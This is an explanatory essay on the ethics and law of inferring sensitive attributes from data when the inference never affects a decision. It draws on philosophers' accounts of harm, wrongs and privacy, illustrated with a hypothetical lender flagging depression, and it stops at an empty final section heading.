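# Is inferring a sensitive attribute already a harm, even if it never changes the decision?

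## What counts as an inference, a harm and a wrong

An inference about a person is a conclusion that someone draws from other information and that the person never stated. It is usually a probability. Companies, public bodies and researchers now use computers to draw such conclusions in bulk. Some concern sensitive attributes, which are traits such as health, religion, politics, ethnicity or sexual orientation that people tend to think are especially serious to expose or misuse. In a much-cited case, the American retailer Target inferred from a customer's shopping history that she was pregnant, and used that to predict what she would buy next. Landis and Kroll (2024), in *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework*, use the case to illustrate how ordinary records can lead to an intimate conclusion.

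Most complaints about inferring sensitive attributes concern what happens afterwards, such as an unwelcome advertisement or a refused loan. Suppose instead that a firm infers a sensitive attribute and then treats the customer exactly as it would have done anyway. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether she still has a complaint. Sometimes they value different things, and sometimes they only mean different things by "harm" or "unused".

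### Provided, observed and inferred data

European regulators sort personal data by how a controller (the person or organisation that decides why and how to process them) obtains them. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) set out three categories. Provided data are what a person hands over, such as the age she types into a profile. Observed data come from her use of a service or device, such as the posts she liked, her phone's GPS coordinates, and her visits to other websites that carry the platform's tracking code. Inferred data are what the controller derives from provided or observed data. For example, a platform might conclude from her browsing that she is likely to want a certain product. The Board published this text for consultation in September 2020, and the adopted version keeps the three categories, as the law firm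 Burges Salmon (2021) records.

A person knows what she typed in and can often find out what her phone reports. An inference is harder to anticipate, and she has no obvious way to withhold it because she never had it to give. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) accordingly describe inferred data as "new" personal data. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, wrote them to explain the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law.

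The Working Party also borrows the Council of Europe's division of profiling into three steps: collecting data, analysing them for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. Only the last step produces an inference about a particular person. A researcher who finds that a spending pattern is more common among people with depression has not yet inferred anything about any one shopper. Similarly, the Working Party does not count it as profiling when a business sorts its customers by age or sex only to get an overview of them.

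Landis and Kroll also distinguish re-identification, which means putting a name back on an anonymous record, from what they call operational inference, which means working out a sensitive attribute. This report is about operational inference, usually by someone who already knows whose record it is.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have depression. None of the 100 has mentioned it. The lender can see how all the applicants spend their money, and one pattern appears in 60 of the 100 with depression and in 90 of the other 900. The lender's software flags everyone who shows the pattern.

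| | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged applicant has depression. It takes the share of all applicants who have depression and show the pattern, and divides it by the share who show the pattern for whatever reason. Depression has a base rate of 0.1; the pattern appears in 0.6 of those who have it and in 0.1 of those who do not. So:

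P(depression | flag) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

Of the 150 applicants the software flags, 60 have depression and 90 do not, so a flagged applicant has a 40% chance of having it. The pattern is six times as common among applicants with depression, but most flags are false because applicants without depression outnumber those with it nine to one. The software also misses 40 of the 100 applicants who have depression.

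The lender has learned something about the unflagged applicants too. Their chance of depression drops from 10% to a little under 5% (40 out of 850). If inferring something about a person's health is objectionable in itself, the lender seems to have done it to all 1,000 applicants, not only the 150 it flagged.

Whether the lender has recorded something false depends on what it stores. A score of 0.4 correctly describes flagged applicants as a group, and remains correct even if a particular applicant turns out to be well. But if the lender stores the word "depressed" for everyone it flags, that record is false for the 90 who are not depressed.

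Now add the condition that makes the example useful: the lender approves loans on income and repayment history alone. Every applicant gets the answer that she would have got had the software never run. (Depression may itself have cost some applicants income or a missed payment, and so have affected their result. That would be an effect of the illness. The flag would still have done nothing.)

### Three readings of "never changes the decision"

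The lender ignores the flag, which is stored in a database field that no loan officer opens and that the approval rule does not use.

In a variation of this case, a loan officer sees the flag, thinks about it, and reaches the same decision that income and repayment history would have given. The officer may have decided to set the flag aside, or may have counted it against the applicant, whose income was high enough that she got the loan anyway. The decision is the same either way, but in the second case the officer did hold her supposed illness against her, and with a slightly lower salary she would have lost the loan over it.

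There may also be no decision, as when an analyst runs the software over a set of account holders who haven't applied for anything and files the output. The Working Party notes that profiling can take place without automated decisions, and gives the example of a data broker that sorts people into segments by their interests. The broker sells these segments to advertisers, who act on them, so the example involves no decision only if we suppose that nobody buys the list.

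An argument can work for one of these situations and fail for another. An objection to judging people by their illnesses clearly applies to the officer who counted the flag against the applicant, but it may not apply to a field that nobody reads. An objection to the lender knowing, or half-knowing, applies wherever the flag exists, but its defenders would have to explain who knows anything when no person has looked. "The decision" also has to be read broadly, or the question becomes too easy. Even if the lender approves the loan, charging a higher interest rate or making an extra phone call to check the applicant's circumstances changes how it treats her.

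### Harm

Philosophers most often define harm by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) gives a formal statement of this view, called the counterfactual comparative account. An event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of the event. The closest such world is the complete way things might have gone without the event that differs least from what actually happened.

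If the lender had never run the software, the flagged applicant would have received the same loan on the same terms. She would also have felt no different, since she never hears of the flag. If only those things count, the flag did not harm her on this account. Carlson (2018) words the account to cover benefits in the same way, so by that test the flag did not benefit her either.

But the account compares two lives without specifying what makes a life go better. If only experiences matter, the two lives are equally good. If it is bad for a person when things she cares about go against her wishes, even when she doesn't notice, the flagged life may be slightly worse, provided the applicant minds strangers guessing about her health.

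Counterfactual accounts are dominant but have critics. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that they get most ordinary cases wrong, because it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that she would not have been. The lender example avoids this problem only by stipulating what would have happened, which we can't do with real lenders. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) prefers a comparison over time to the counterfactual one, and also discusses accounts on which harm consists in being badly off, with no comparison at all. These alternatives make little difference in our applicant's case. Her finances and mood are the same after the flag as before it, and on most views, having a flag she never hears of does not make her badly off.

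In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Feinberg sets out an analysis in which one person harms another by invading her interests, which means blocking or thwarting them. A person has an interest in something when she has a stake in it, so that she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Merely wanting something is not enough. A football fan who has placed no bet may badly want the team to win, but ordinarily has no stake in the result.

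Feinberg then separates the fulfilment of a want from its satisfaction. A want is fulfilled when what the person wants comes about. Satisfaction is the pleasant feeling she usually gets when she believes that it has. Harm lies in thwarting the want, not in the disappointment, so a person can be harmed without ever finding out. Feinberg's best example is libel. If an enemy spreads lies about you among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, and they come to despise you, you have lost your good name, in which you had a stake, even if you never hear about it.

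The lender's 90 applicants with false flags seem most like the libel victim, but nobody forms any opinion of them from an ignored flag, whereas hundreds of people think worse of the libel victim. Feinberg's example of a trespasser who takes a single unobserved step inside a landowner's gate may be a closer match. That step invades the landowner's interest in exclusive possession. Feinberg concedes, however, that one can doubt whether such possessory interests are rational, and the same doubt applies to an interest in nobody's ever computing a probability about one's health. On this account, then, whether an unused inference is a harm depends on whether people have a real stake in not being the subject of such inferences, rather than just a dislike of the idea.

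Legal writers on privacy have often defined harm more narrowly. Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011) recognises two main kinds of privacy harm: the perception of unwanted observation, and the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. An inference that its subject never learns of and that nobody uses is neither kind. Calo considers an employee who looks at a record and forms no judgment, without anyone ever finding out, and accepts that this is not a harm under his theory. The American judge Richard Posner reaches a similar conclusion in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008) with a harsher example, in which a stranger in a distant country sees secretly taken nude photographs of a woman before they are destroyed. Posner holds that this does her no practical harm, though any distress she felt on learning of it would be a harm. Both positions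 imply that a flagged applicant is harmed when she finds out, if finding out upsets her.

Risk is a separate matter. The lender's database might leak, or a new manager might start using the flag. Calo says a risk of harm is not a harm, just as the chance of a burn is not a burn, but other writers count exposure to a risk as a harm in its own right.

### Wrongs without harm

To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to her, whether or not she ends up worse off. Either harm or wrong can occur without the other. In Calo's example of harm without wrong, a man starts a fight out of malice and his victim breaks his nose in self-defence. The broken nose harms the man, but he has no grievance.

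Philosophers often use the undetected voyeur as an example of a wrong without harm. Boonin (2017) discusses a case reported by the journalist Gay Talese, in which Gerald Foos, a motel owner near Denver, purportedly spent decades secretly watching his guests. Foos insisted that this was harmless because the guests were unaware of it. Even if he was right, it still seems that he owed his guests something and betrayed the trust of every one of them.

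Calo agrees that there can be a privacy violation here without a harm, and suggests that we see harm only because we know what the victim does not and project our knowledge onto her. Calo imagines an inventor who can watch creatures on a distant planet through a telescope but can never affect them, and reports no intuition that this is wrong. The comparison is not especially close, because the telescope case removes both any effect on those watched and the relationship of host and guest, which may be what the wrong depended on. Tony Doyle, in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009), argues that covert watching is not even wrong so long as it stays undetected.

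The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein offers a less lurid case, which Healey (2017) uses in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* as the starting point of an argument about what wrongs are. While you are out, Ripstein lets himself into your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off, yet nearly everyone thinks he has wronged you. It is surprisingly hard to explain why if one also accepts what the philosopher David Owens calls the injury hypothesis, that an act wrongs a person because it goes against some interest of hers.

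Owens, who also rejects the hypothesis, proposes that people have a special interest in its being true that others wrong them by using their things without consent. Healey replies that this only names what needed explaining. Another possibility, with which Healey has some sympathy, is that people have an interest in controlling what happens to them and their property, apart from any further effects. If so, the nap sets back that interest and was not harmless in Feinberg's sense.

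Healey mainly suggests giving up the injury hypothesis and letting interests explain wrongs indirectly, through the principles they support. The suggestion is modelled on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. You could reasonably reject a principle that lets strangers use your bed when they like, because of your interests in privacy and in running your own life. You are therefore entitled to expect strangers to stay out of your bed, and one who uses it wrongs you even if this doesn't set back any of your interests.

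On the counterfactual account, the lender harms an applicant only if her life goes worse with the flag than it would have gone without it. It does not, unless things she never notices can make her life worse. On Healey's approach, whether the lender wrongs her depends on whether people could reasonably reject a principle that lets lenders work out illnesses from spending. The burdens that such a principle would place on people generally matter here, including the burdens from flags that lenders do use. A lender might therefore wrong an applicant whom it has not harmed.

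The lender's inference might equally not wrong anyone. Foos watched what his guests did behind closed doors, whereas the lender only reasoned about records it already held, and it is far from obvious that reasoning is a kind of looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* points out that one can be insensitive to someone's privacy interests without violating any right to privacy. It also covers Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, over one's property and one's person. On her view, anyone who claims that the lender violated a right to privacy would need to identify which of those rights the inference infringed.

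### The main positions

Some privacy theorists hold that inferring a trait a person has kept to herself invades her privacy, even if nobody uses the result. Jakob Mainz defends the opposite claim, the Inference Principle, under which inferences from legitimately obtained information never violate anyone's right to privacy. Some philosophers who work on the ethics of belief think that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if nobody acts on it, which raises the question of whether a score can too. European data-protection law applies to inferred personal data as soon as a controller creates them, with stricter rules for special categories such as health. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt would add a right to reasonable inferences, under which controllers would have to justify high-risk inferences and people could challenge them. Other reformers would regulate only what organisations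 do with inferences. On the outcome-only view, common in work on algorithmic fairness, a system is unfair only through the decisions or results it produces for people. People who accept Calo's account of harm hold that an inference does no harm until its subject learns of it or somebody uses it against her.

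## The case that inferring a trait invades privacy

An obvious reply to the claim that an inference can invade a person's privacy is that she gave the information away herself. The Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, relied on this reply in 2014 when it launched a web app called Radar. The app scanned the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter and alerted the subscriber if someone appeared to be in distress. Nobody asked or told the people whose tweets it scanned. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Critics started a petition against Radar within a couple of days, and nine days after the launch the charity took the app down for good.

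Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, find the same reasoning in Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thinks a person can waive her right to privacy over a picture by leaving it where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it. This reasoning seems to extend to whatever the visitor can work out from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that waiving a right means releasing other people from a duty, which a person can only do on purpose.

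She can accidentally make a duty impossible to fulfil. If your neighbours quarrel so loudly that you can't help hearing them, you do nothing wrong by hearing. But you still shouldn't listen closely or repeat what they say. Rumbold and Wilson think this is true of rights in general. A neighbour who has your garden key so that he can water the flowers isn't entitled to use your swimming pool, even though the key lets him in.

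The lender with 1,000 applicants is closer to the neighbour with the key than to someone reading public tweets, because its applicants never published their spending. They presumably let the lender see it to get a loan, and doing so did not mean they agreed to have it searched for signs of depression.

### Annabel and Sherlock Holmes

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress with a rare genetic disorder that is very hard to diagnose and that she wants to keep private. To encourage people to donate genetic data to research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, unaware that a specialist could find the disorder in it. Brian, a researcher in genetic medicine, finds it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson argue that Annabel waived her right to privacy over the DNA but not over the diagnosis, which she never meant to publish, so Brian violates that right. Even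 if she was foolish not to realise what her DNA would show, they think she keeps the right, just as a driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in the car still owns the car.

Brian went to the press, and that may be all he did wrong, so Annabel's case is a poor guide to inferences that are never used. In a variation without the publicity, Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and tells him some stories, from which he deduces that she has the disorder. If she has not waived her right over that fact, Holmes infringes that right by making any effort to deduce the fact, even if he tells no one.

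This result looks odd, and it applies to much of ordinary life. People notice that a colleague has started to dress differently and conclude that he has a new partner, or they realise from a few remarks over a family meal that a sister has lost her job. Rumbold and Wilson accept the result anyway. In their view, if you know that your sister is trying to keep the news to herself, you infringe her right to privacy by working it out.

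They soften the claim by distinguishing infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes a right by going against it, perhaps with good reason, as a detective might, and violates it only if doing so is wrong all things considered. They also accept that many inferences are involuntary. A guest who tastes a friend's coq au vin may be unable to help concluding that the friend's claim to have spent the summer training as a chef is false. They exempt judgments of character, because whether someone is wise or modest is for other people to decide and was never that person's to disclose or withhold. The duty also covers only information that one has reason to think the person wanted to keep private, so Brian may tell the newspapers the colour of Annabel's eyes.

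These limits don't help the lender much. It ran software that looks for depression, so it can't claim that it drew the conclusion involuntarily, and it has good reason to think that people who have never mentioned an illness would rather keep it private. Rumbold and Wilson similarly distinguish analysing tweets for suicidal thoughts from analysing them for signs of flu, which carries no stigma and which people tweet about freely. The exemption for character is a harder problem, because a lender that scored its applicants for "reliability" might try to claim it even if the score rose and fell with their mental health.

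The argument also has a gap, because it shows that Annabel has not given up a right over the diagnosis, but not that she had a right against others inferring it in the first place. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz describe the right to privacy as a claim to exclude others from one's personal information, together with a power to waive that claim. They point out that this structure leaves open whether the claim covers inference. Rumbold and Wilson mostly rely on our reactions to cases, which people who find nothing wrong with what Holmes did will not share.

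### Munch's symmetry thesis

Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, tries to fill the gap by comparing a prediction with a kind of snooping that nearly everyone condemns. His argument has four steps:

1. If B uses an X-ray device to find out what is in A's private safe, without A's consent, B violates A's right to privacy.
2. B could instead leave the safe alone and feed ordinary facts about A into a program that predicts what is in it, about as reliably as the device would show it.
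3. If the X-ray violates A's right and the prediction does not, there must be some difference between them that bears on why violating privacy is wrong.
4. No such difference separates predictions as a class from X-rays as a class, so a prediction can violate the right too.

Munch draws the fairly modest conclusion that looking and predicting do not necessarily differ morally. He leaves it to a fuller theory of privacy to determine which predictions are wrong. His argument depends mostly on the fourth step, where he goes through the possible differences between the two.

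The most promising candidate is the quality of the evidence. A prediction of this kind is what philosophers call a statistical syllogism: most Fs are Gs, this is an F, so this is probably a G. Such reasoning can justify a high credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1), but many philosophers doubt that it can justify outright belief.

They often explain the doubt with two conditions on knowledge. Evidence is sensitive if it would have been different had the conclusion been false, and safe if a belief based on it could not easily have been mistaken. An X-ray of a safe normally meets both conditions, since it would have looked different if the safe had been empty. A prediction from A's age and occupation may meet neither, because those facts would have been the same if A had emptied the safe that morning.

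The contrast is less sharp than it looks. A can jam the X-ray device, and whether statistical evidence is sensitive depends partly on what causes the pattern. If depression itself causes the spending pattern that the lender's software detects, an applicant who had never become ill would not have shown it, so the evidence is sensitive. If night shifts cause both the illness and the spending, she might have shown the pattern even if she had never become ill.

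Munch's main reply is that even a real difference in evidence matters only if it bears on the reasons for protecting privacy. One of those reasons is the fear of how people will use what they learn. A high probability that a man is gay is enough for someone who harasses gay men to act on, even if it falls short of knowledge in the philosopher's sense, and research on discrimination suggests that people readily act on much weaker proxies. Prediction can therefore expose a person to later harm, just as an X-ray can.

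This is a good reply if the question is whether predictions are dangerous, but it is a weaker reply to someone who objects to an unused inference, because the danger comes from use and shrinks as use becomes less likely. Munch argues that looking into someone's affairs can be wrong as a step in a plan to do harm, even if the step itself does no damage, and compares it to a man buying rat poison in order to kill his wife. The comparison doesn't fit the lender, which has made an inference that could be used to do harm but has no plan to use it that way.

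Autonomy is a better basis for objecting to unused inferences. Joel Feinberg, who counts the unheard libel as a harm, includes in autonomy the right to decide what personal information to disclose or conceal. An accurate prediction takes that decision away about as effectively as an X-ray does, whatever the predictor does next. But how much it takes away depends on its accuracy. A flagged applicant has a 40% chance of having depression, so a loan officer who understands the flag will still think the applicant probably doesn't have it.

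Another candidate comes from Thomas Nagel, who thinks there is something bad about "naked exposure" in itself, whether or not anyone disapproves of what they see. Munch tests the idea with two bathrooms. In one, B watches A through a hidden camera, though steam from the shower blurs the picture. In the other, B has only noticed some mundane facts about A, and an algorithm uses them to predict exactly what A is doing. In both cases, B's conclusion has a probative value of about 0.85. Munch grants, for the sake of argument, that only the camera exposes A nakedly and that this makes the camera case worse.

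He denies that this is an objection to prediction as such. If one magazine printed a photograph of a celebrity on the toilet and another printed a careful written description of it, the evidence would be the same, but only the photograph would seem nakedly exposing. If the algorithm in the bathroom case produced a realistic fake video of A instead of a number, that would seem as bad as the camera, although the evidence would be purely statistical. So naked exposure depends on how the information is presented, and both direct and statistical evidence can be presented in an exposing way or not.

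The reply works, but it leaves a difference between most inferences and a hidden camera. An inferred score is usually just a number in a database, and it doesn't show anyone naked. If being seen naked is a large part of what makes hidden cameras wrong, most inferences are much less objectionable, even when they are just as accurate.

Accuracy raises a further difficulty, because the thesis compares predictions and X-rays of similar reliability. Munch is concerned with "sufficiently high" credences but sets no threshold. Before running any software, the lender knows that one applicant in ten has depression. That justifies a credence of 0.1 that any given applicant has it, and knowing a base rate can hardly violate anyone's privacy. At a credence of 0.85, the comparison with the X-ray is persuasive. The lender's credence of 0.4 is between the two, and the argument doesn't settle whether it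 is high enough to violate privacy.

The claim that inferring a trait invades privacy contradicts the Inference Principle, which Jakob Mainz defends in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2024). The principle makes no exception for accurate predictions.

### Access and control

How an inference affects someone's privacy also depends on what privacy is. Hernández (2025), in *The Epistemology of Privacy*, sorts most philosophical definitions into two families. On an access account, a person has privacy over a fact with respect to someone else as long as that other person has not accessed it. On a control account, she has privacy as long as she has some form of control over the fact.

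Control and access accounts of privacy differ on information that someone has collected but never looked at. In one of Hernández's examples, a hacker breaks into a person's smart speaker and stores every recording but never plays them. On a control account, the speaker's owner has lost privacy because she no longer controls what happens to the recordings. On an access account, she hasn't lost any yet, though she could at any moment.

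The lender's flag, stored in a field that no officer opens, is similar. On an access account of privacy, the applicant loses none. On a control account, she seems to lose some, since she can't stop an officer from opening the field. But once the lender had her spending records, she couldn't stop it from running the software either. She had lost much of her control before anyone inferred anything, and the flag only saves the lender some time.

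Hernández argues that a person loses privacy over a fact only if someone else comes to believe it, the belief is true, and something such as good evidence or a reliable method connects the belief to the truth. On this view, the 90 applicants falsely flagged as depressed keep their privacy even if an officer believes the flags, because they have no depression to discover. The 40 applicants whose depression the software missed have their condition slightly better hidden than before, because the lender now thinks they are less likely to be ill.

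Munch is less sure that misleading evidence leaves privacy intact. He imagines a gay man who, on all the available evidence, appears to be straight. People who conclude that he is very probably straight have not learned his orientation, but they may have learned something true about him, namely how likely he is to be straight given that evidence.

If privacy depends on control, a false inference can invade it as seriously as a true one. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor bases the right to privacy on people's interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. An applicant who has kept quiet about her health loses some of that control when an officer reads that she may be depressed, whether or not she is.

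Some inferences are certain, while others are only probable. Munch and Mainz describe identical twins, Peter and Carl. When Peter announces online that he has a hereditary disposition to heart disease, anyone who knows Carl is his identical twin can be certain that Carl has it too. On an access account, Carl loses privacy to them even though he disclosed nothing. But if 90% of the people who drive a certain car vote Republican, someone who knows Peter drives one can still be wrong about his vote.

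On Hernández's definition, even an applicant who does have depression loses no privacy when an officer reads 0.4 and adjusts his confidence to match, because he doesn't believe that she has it. This seems too lenient, since he knows more about her health than he did before. Munch proposes that people can also have "credal privacy", which concerns other people's degrees of confidence as well as their full beliefs. If they can, an officer's move from 0.1 to 0.4 might reduce the applicant's credal privacy.

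A control account of privacy tends to condemn too much, though it may seem the natural choice for someone who objects to inferences. In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) imagines that you email your friends to say you have fallen in love, but your housemate has hacked the email provider so that nobody can decipher the message. You have lost control over who learns your news, yet nobody has learned anything, and it would be strange to say that the housemate infringed your right to privacy.

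Menges still holds that personal information should be up to us, but he does not think this means having an effective choice. On his view, others infringe your right when they make personal information flow in a way that does not express, or conflicts with, your "deep self", which he explains in terms of your stable intrinsic desires. So an officer who reads an accurate flag would presumably infringe the applicant's right if the applicant cares about keeping her illness to herself. If no one has read the flag, it is hard to say that information has flowed to anyone.

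Other philosophers think that control accounts cannot be fixed. Lundgren argues in *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control* (2020) that a control theorist can answer either of two counterexamples but not both. Mainz argues in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy* that the one version of the control account that avoids the usual counterexamples turns into an access account.

### Losing privacy and having the right violated

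There are good reasons to think that people can violate someone's right to privacy without reducing that person's privacy. If so, an access account doesn't imply that an unread score is harmless to privacy, though it seems to. Munch gives two examples in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy ...*. Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house and never watches the footage. Shoshana reads Linda's diary, but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. On an access account neither victim has lost any privacy, yet Barrack and Shoshana both seem to have violated a right. Many people react the same way to the US National Security Agency programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, in which the agency collected huge amounts of phone and internet data and mostly never looked at them.

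A person can also lose privacy without anyone violating their right to it. On an access account, someone who tells a friend a secret has less privacy than before, but the friend has done nothing wrong by listening. Hernández therefore treats privacy as a morally neutral state that depends only on whether others have accessed the information, and says that the right to privacy also concerns how they go about getting it.

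Munch's explanation is that every act that violates the right is a form of inquiry. To inquire, a person must want the answer to a question and take steps towards it, which for Munch can include making inferences as well as gathering evidence. An inquiry can stop early, as Barrack's did, or reach the wrong answer, as Shoshana's did, and still violate someone's right. Inquiry is necessary for a violation but not sufficient, since most inquiries violate nobody's rights.

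The account fits the lender's unread flag rather well. Munch, following Thomson, thinks that buying an X-ray device violates nobody's right until the owner points it at someone. Buying the software is like buying the device, and running the software on the applicants is like using the device on them. So the lender has already inquired into the health of all 1,000 people by the time the results reach the unopened field, even if the results are wrong and nobody reads them. Whether the right forbids this particular inquiry is a separate question, which the symmetry thesis bears on.

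Philosophers who explain the same examples differently would judge the lender differently. Carissa Véliz holds that a person violates someone's right to privacy if he secures a position from which he can invade her privacy, intending to do so now, later or in some circumstance that may never arise. A lender with no such intention does not meet that condition. Munch objects that the condition condemns someone who buys an X-ray device to spy on a neighbour and then never uses it. On the risk view, which Lundgren has defended, the right includes a claim that others not put one's privacy at substantial risk, so whether the lender violates it depends in large part on how well the lender protects its database. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects Munch's account and holds that the gap between privacy and the right to it is not especially puzzling,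 because there are similar gaps between other values and the rights to them.

These views are hard to choose between when the evidence consists of reactions to invented cases. Molly Powell (2025), in *Privacy: Concept, Right, and Underlying Values*, suggests that philosophers have relied too heavily on thought experiments to define the right to privacy, even if thought experiments are suitable for defining the concept. The examples make it plausible that someone can violate the right without learning anything. They are less helpful about the lender because, unlike Barrack and Shoshana, it did not enter a home or open a diary.

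Inquiry also requires someone to want an answer, so an account based on inquiry has trouble explaining how someone could violate privacy by accident. Marmor gives the example of Bob, who is playing with a new X-ray machine and points it at what he takes to be a bare wall in Mary's house. Bob isn't trying to find anything out, but Marmor is inclined to say that he inadvertently violates Mary's right to privacy. Munch accepts this and widens his account to cover steps that could form part of an inquiry, even if the person taking them has no question in mind. On this wider account, a firm might violate its customers' right to privacy if its marketing software happened to sort them by whether they were depressed, even if nobody at the firm had ever wondered about their health.

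## The case that inferring from lawfully held information invades nothing

The lender's software uses only records that the lender already holds. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that drawing a conclusion from them cannot violate a right to privacy, even if the applicant badly wants to hide that conclusion.

The philosophers mostly start from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 article *The Right to Privacy*. Thomson holds that nobody has a right that other people not know some fact. She writes, in a passage Mainz quotes in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, that you can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at or listening to him, but not by "simply knowing something about him".

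This fits Thomson's view of the right as a cluster of other rights, which lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate with a watch. Because the watch is yours, others may not take it, and she thinks they may not look at it without your permission either. You tacitly permit everyone to look when you wear it in the street, but not when you keep it at home, so someone who looks at it there violates your right.

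Thomson is almost as permissive about what people do with facts once they have them. Suppose your acquaintances gossip about you, having learned everything they pass on without violating your rights or breaking a confidence. Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* quotes her as saying that they don't violate any right of yours by gossiping. An inference that nobody repeats is a much smaller matter than gossip, so anyone who agrees with her should find it hard to object to the lender's unread flag. The Pomona College lecturer disagrees with her, and thinks that a person whose secrets are being spread can sometimes correctly say that the gossips have violated her moral right to privacy.

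Thomson distinguishes knowing a fact from finding it out, and running software is a way of finding something out. To clear the lender, her defenders still need to show that this way of finding out doesn't violate the right.

### The Inference Principle

Jakob Mainz defends the Inference Principle, the principle that no inference from legitimately obtained information violates anyone's right to privacy. He uses "legitimately" to mean in a morally acceptable way, such as with the person's consent, but takes no position on exactly what that requires.

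In Mainz's first example, Smith tells Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis in his living room, and sends pictures. Tom, a doctor, knows from a textbook that people are on dialysis only if their kidneys don't work properly. Smith doesn't know this and may not want Tom to know about his kidneys. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys don't work properly, and Mainz thinks Tom has plainly not violated Smith's right to privacy. Few people would disagree, though that may be partly because a doctor could hardly avoid making the inference.

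The second example is closer to the lender's case. Jones is proud of his pickup truck and often tells his neighbour Tim technical details about it. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public databases and finds that people who own that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He then applies the model to Jones, and it might estimate an 85% chance that Jones votes Republican. Jones always does, but he doesn't want Tim to know and has no idea that Tim can infer it from his truck. Mainz still sees no violation, even though the inference is statistical, a machine makes it, and Tim went looking for it.

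Both examples rest on the general argument that unobjectionable steps from an unobjectionable starting point can't lead to an objectionable result. Mainz compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just distribution through a series of just steps. On Nozick's theory, knowing who has what isn't enough to tell whether a distribution is just, because you also need to know how it came about. Similarly, Mainz thinks you can't tell whether an inference is legitimate by asking the person it concerns whether she minds.

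Nozick's theory is controversial because it permits enormous inequality. Mainz replies that unequal knowledge doesn't seem unjust the way unequal wealth does. If one acquaintance knows a lot about you and another knows nothing, the second has no complaint. One person's knowing a fact also leaves it available to everyone else.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that inferring is itself one of the steps. Someone who thinks it is wrong to infer a hidden illness will accept the principle about just steps but deny that the last step was just. Mainz therefore needs a separate reason to think that inferring is innocent, and he finds it partly in Thomson. If knowing something can't violate the right, any violation must lie in how someone came to know it. He also appeals to the common view that a thought can't violate anyone's rights, so a man with racist thoughts violates nobody's rights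 until he acts on them.

Mainz adds that his argument would hold even if thoughts could violate rights, because in the truck example the computer makes the inference and Tim only reads the result. But if the inference consists in running a program, it is an act, and freedom of thought doesn't protect it. Munch, who holds that an inquiry can violate privacy even if the inquirer learns nothing, could say that Tim's inquiry into Jones began when he put the question to the computer. People who side with Mainz about the truck mostly rely on their reaction to the case, as Rumbold and Wilson do with Annabel.

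### Looking away from the truck

Mainz has a stronger argument against the opposing view, that Tim has a duty not to infer what he knows Jones wants to hide. Suppose Tim already knew how trucks relate to votes before Jones moved in, and knows he won't be able to help drawing the conclusion once he sees what Jones drives. Tim would then seem to have a duty to look away when Jones comes home. If Jones started talking about the truck, Tim would have to cover his ears, even though Jones wants him to listen. And if Tim had all the facts but reasoned too poorly to connect them, he would have a duty to avoid introductory logic courses.

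Rumbold and Wilson excuse people who can't help making an inference. Mainz answers that although Tim can't help making the inference once he has seen the truck, he can avoid looking at it. Rumbold and Wilson might instead say that looking away so often is too much to ask. Mainz replies that this kind of excuse usually allows people to stop only after they have done their share. Someone who has rescued many strangers may be allowed to stop, but she still had to rescue some. By the same reasoning, Tim should look away at least some of the time.

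The argument works well against a duty to avoid arriving at the conclusion, but less well against a duty not to seek it deliberately. Under the second duty, Tim could still admire the truck and listen to Jones, and would be forbidden only to ask the computer how Jones votes. The lender could easily comply by not running a program.

Mainz also argues that a person can waive a right by accident. On some accounts, consent depends on what a person communicates rather than on what she intends, so she can consent to more than she meant to. He concludes that a person who waives her right over some information also waives it over whatever follows from that information.

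He seems to have since moved away from this conclusion. In a later paper, Munch and Mainz imagine that Milton tells his friend Miriam where he spent his holiday. Milton can't know what she will work out from this, because that depends on what else she knows and how well she reasons. If telling her one thing gave her permission to infer everything that follows from it, he would keep giving permissions he couldn't foresee, which Munch and Mainz think would be unfair to him. They conclude that sharing information does not waive whatever rights people have against inferences from it, and leave open whether people have any such rights. If they are right, the Inference Principle can be true only if people have none, at least against those who got the original information legitimately.

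### What counts as legitimately obtained

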